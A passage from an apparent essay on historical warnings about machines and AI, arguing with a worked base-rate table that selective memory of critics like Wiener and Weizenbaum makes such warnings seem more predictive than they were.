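But many of the warnings were not forecasts. In the same essay, Wiener warned that machines would carry out people's instructions even when people should have asked for something else. This happened with the 9 per cent rule in 2010 and with feeds that rewarded angry replies. Some warnings prevent what they predict and then look foolish, which is why people still argue about the year 2000 bug. A reader of the newsletter replied that Wiener's generation had underestimated how hard it would be to build human-level AI, and that people are close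 to it only now. That would explain why the predicted dates were wrong, although people in every decade could have made the same excuse.

People remember Weizenbaum and Bainbridge partly because events bore them out, and have forgotten many critics who worried about machines that worked well. This can make the warnings look more reliable than they were. Suppose that critics warned about 1,000 systems and 50 of them failed badly, as did 450 of another 9,000 that nobody had warned about. Both groups would have failed at the same rate, 5%, so the warnings would not have helped predict which systems failed.

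| | Failed badly | Worked | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody had warned | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Nobody had warned | 450 | 8,550 | 5% |

The warnings in this example don't help predict failure, because a system was just as likely to fail without one. But the people who gave them could look like prophets or cranks, depending on whether a historian collected only the 50 that came true or a newsletter collected only the 950 that didn't.

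Nobody has made such a count for real systems. Pessimists Archive looks for warnings that now seem silly, and Muehlhauser left out the sceptics. When a reader accused him of this, he asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, although Samuel had done so in *Science* in 1960.
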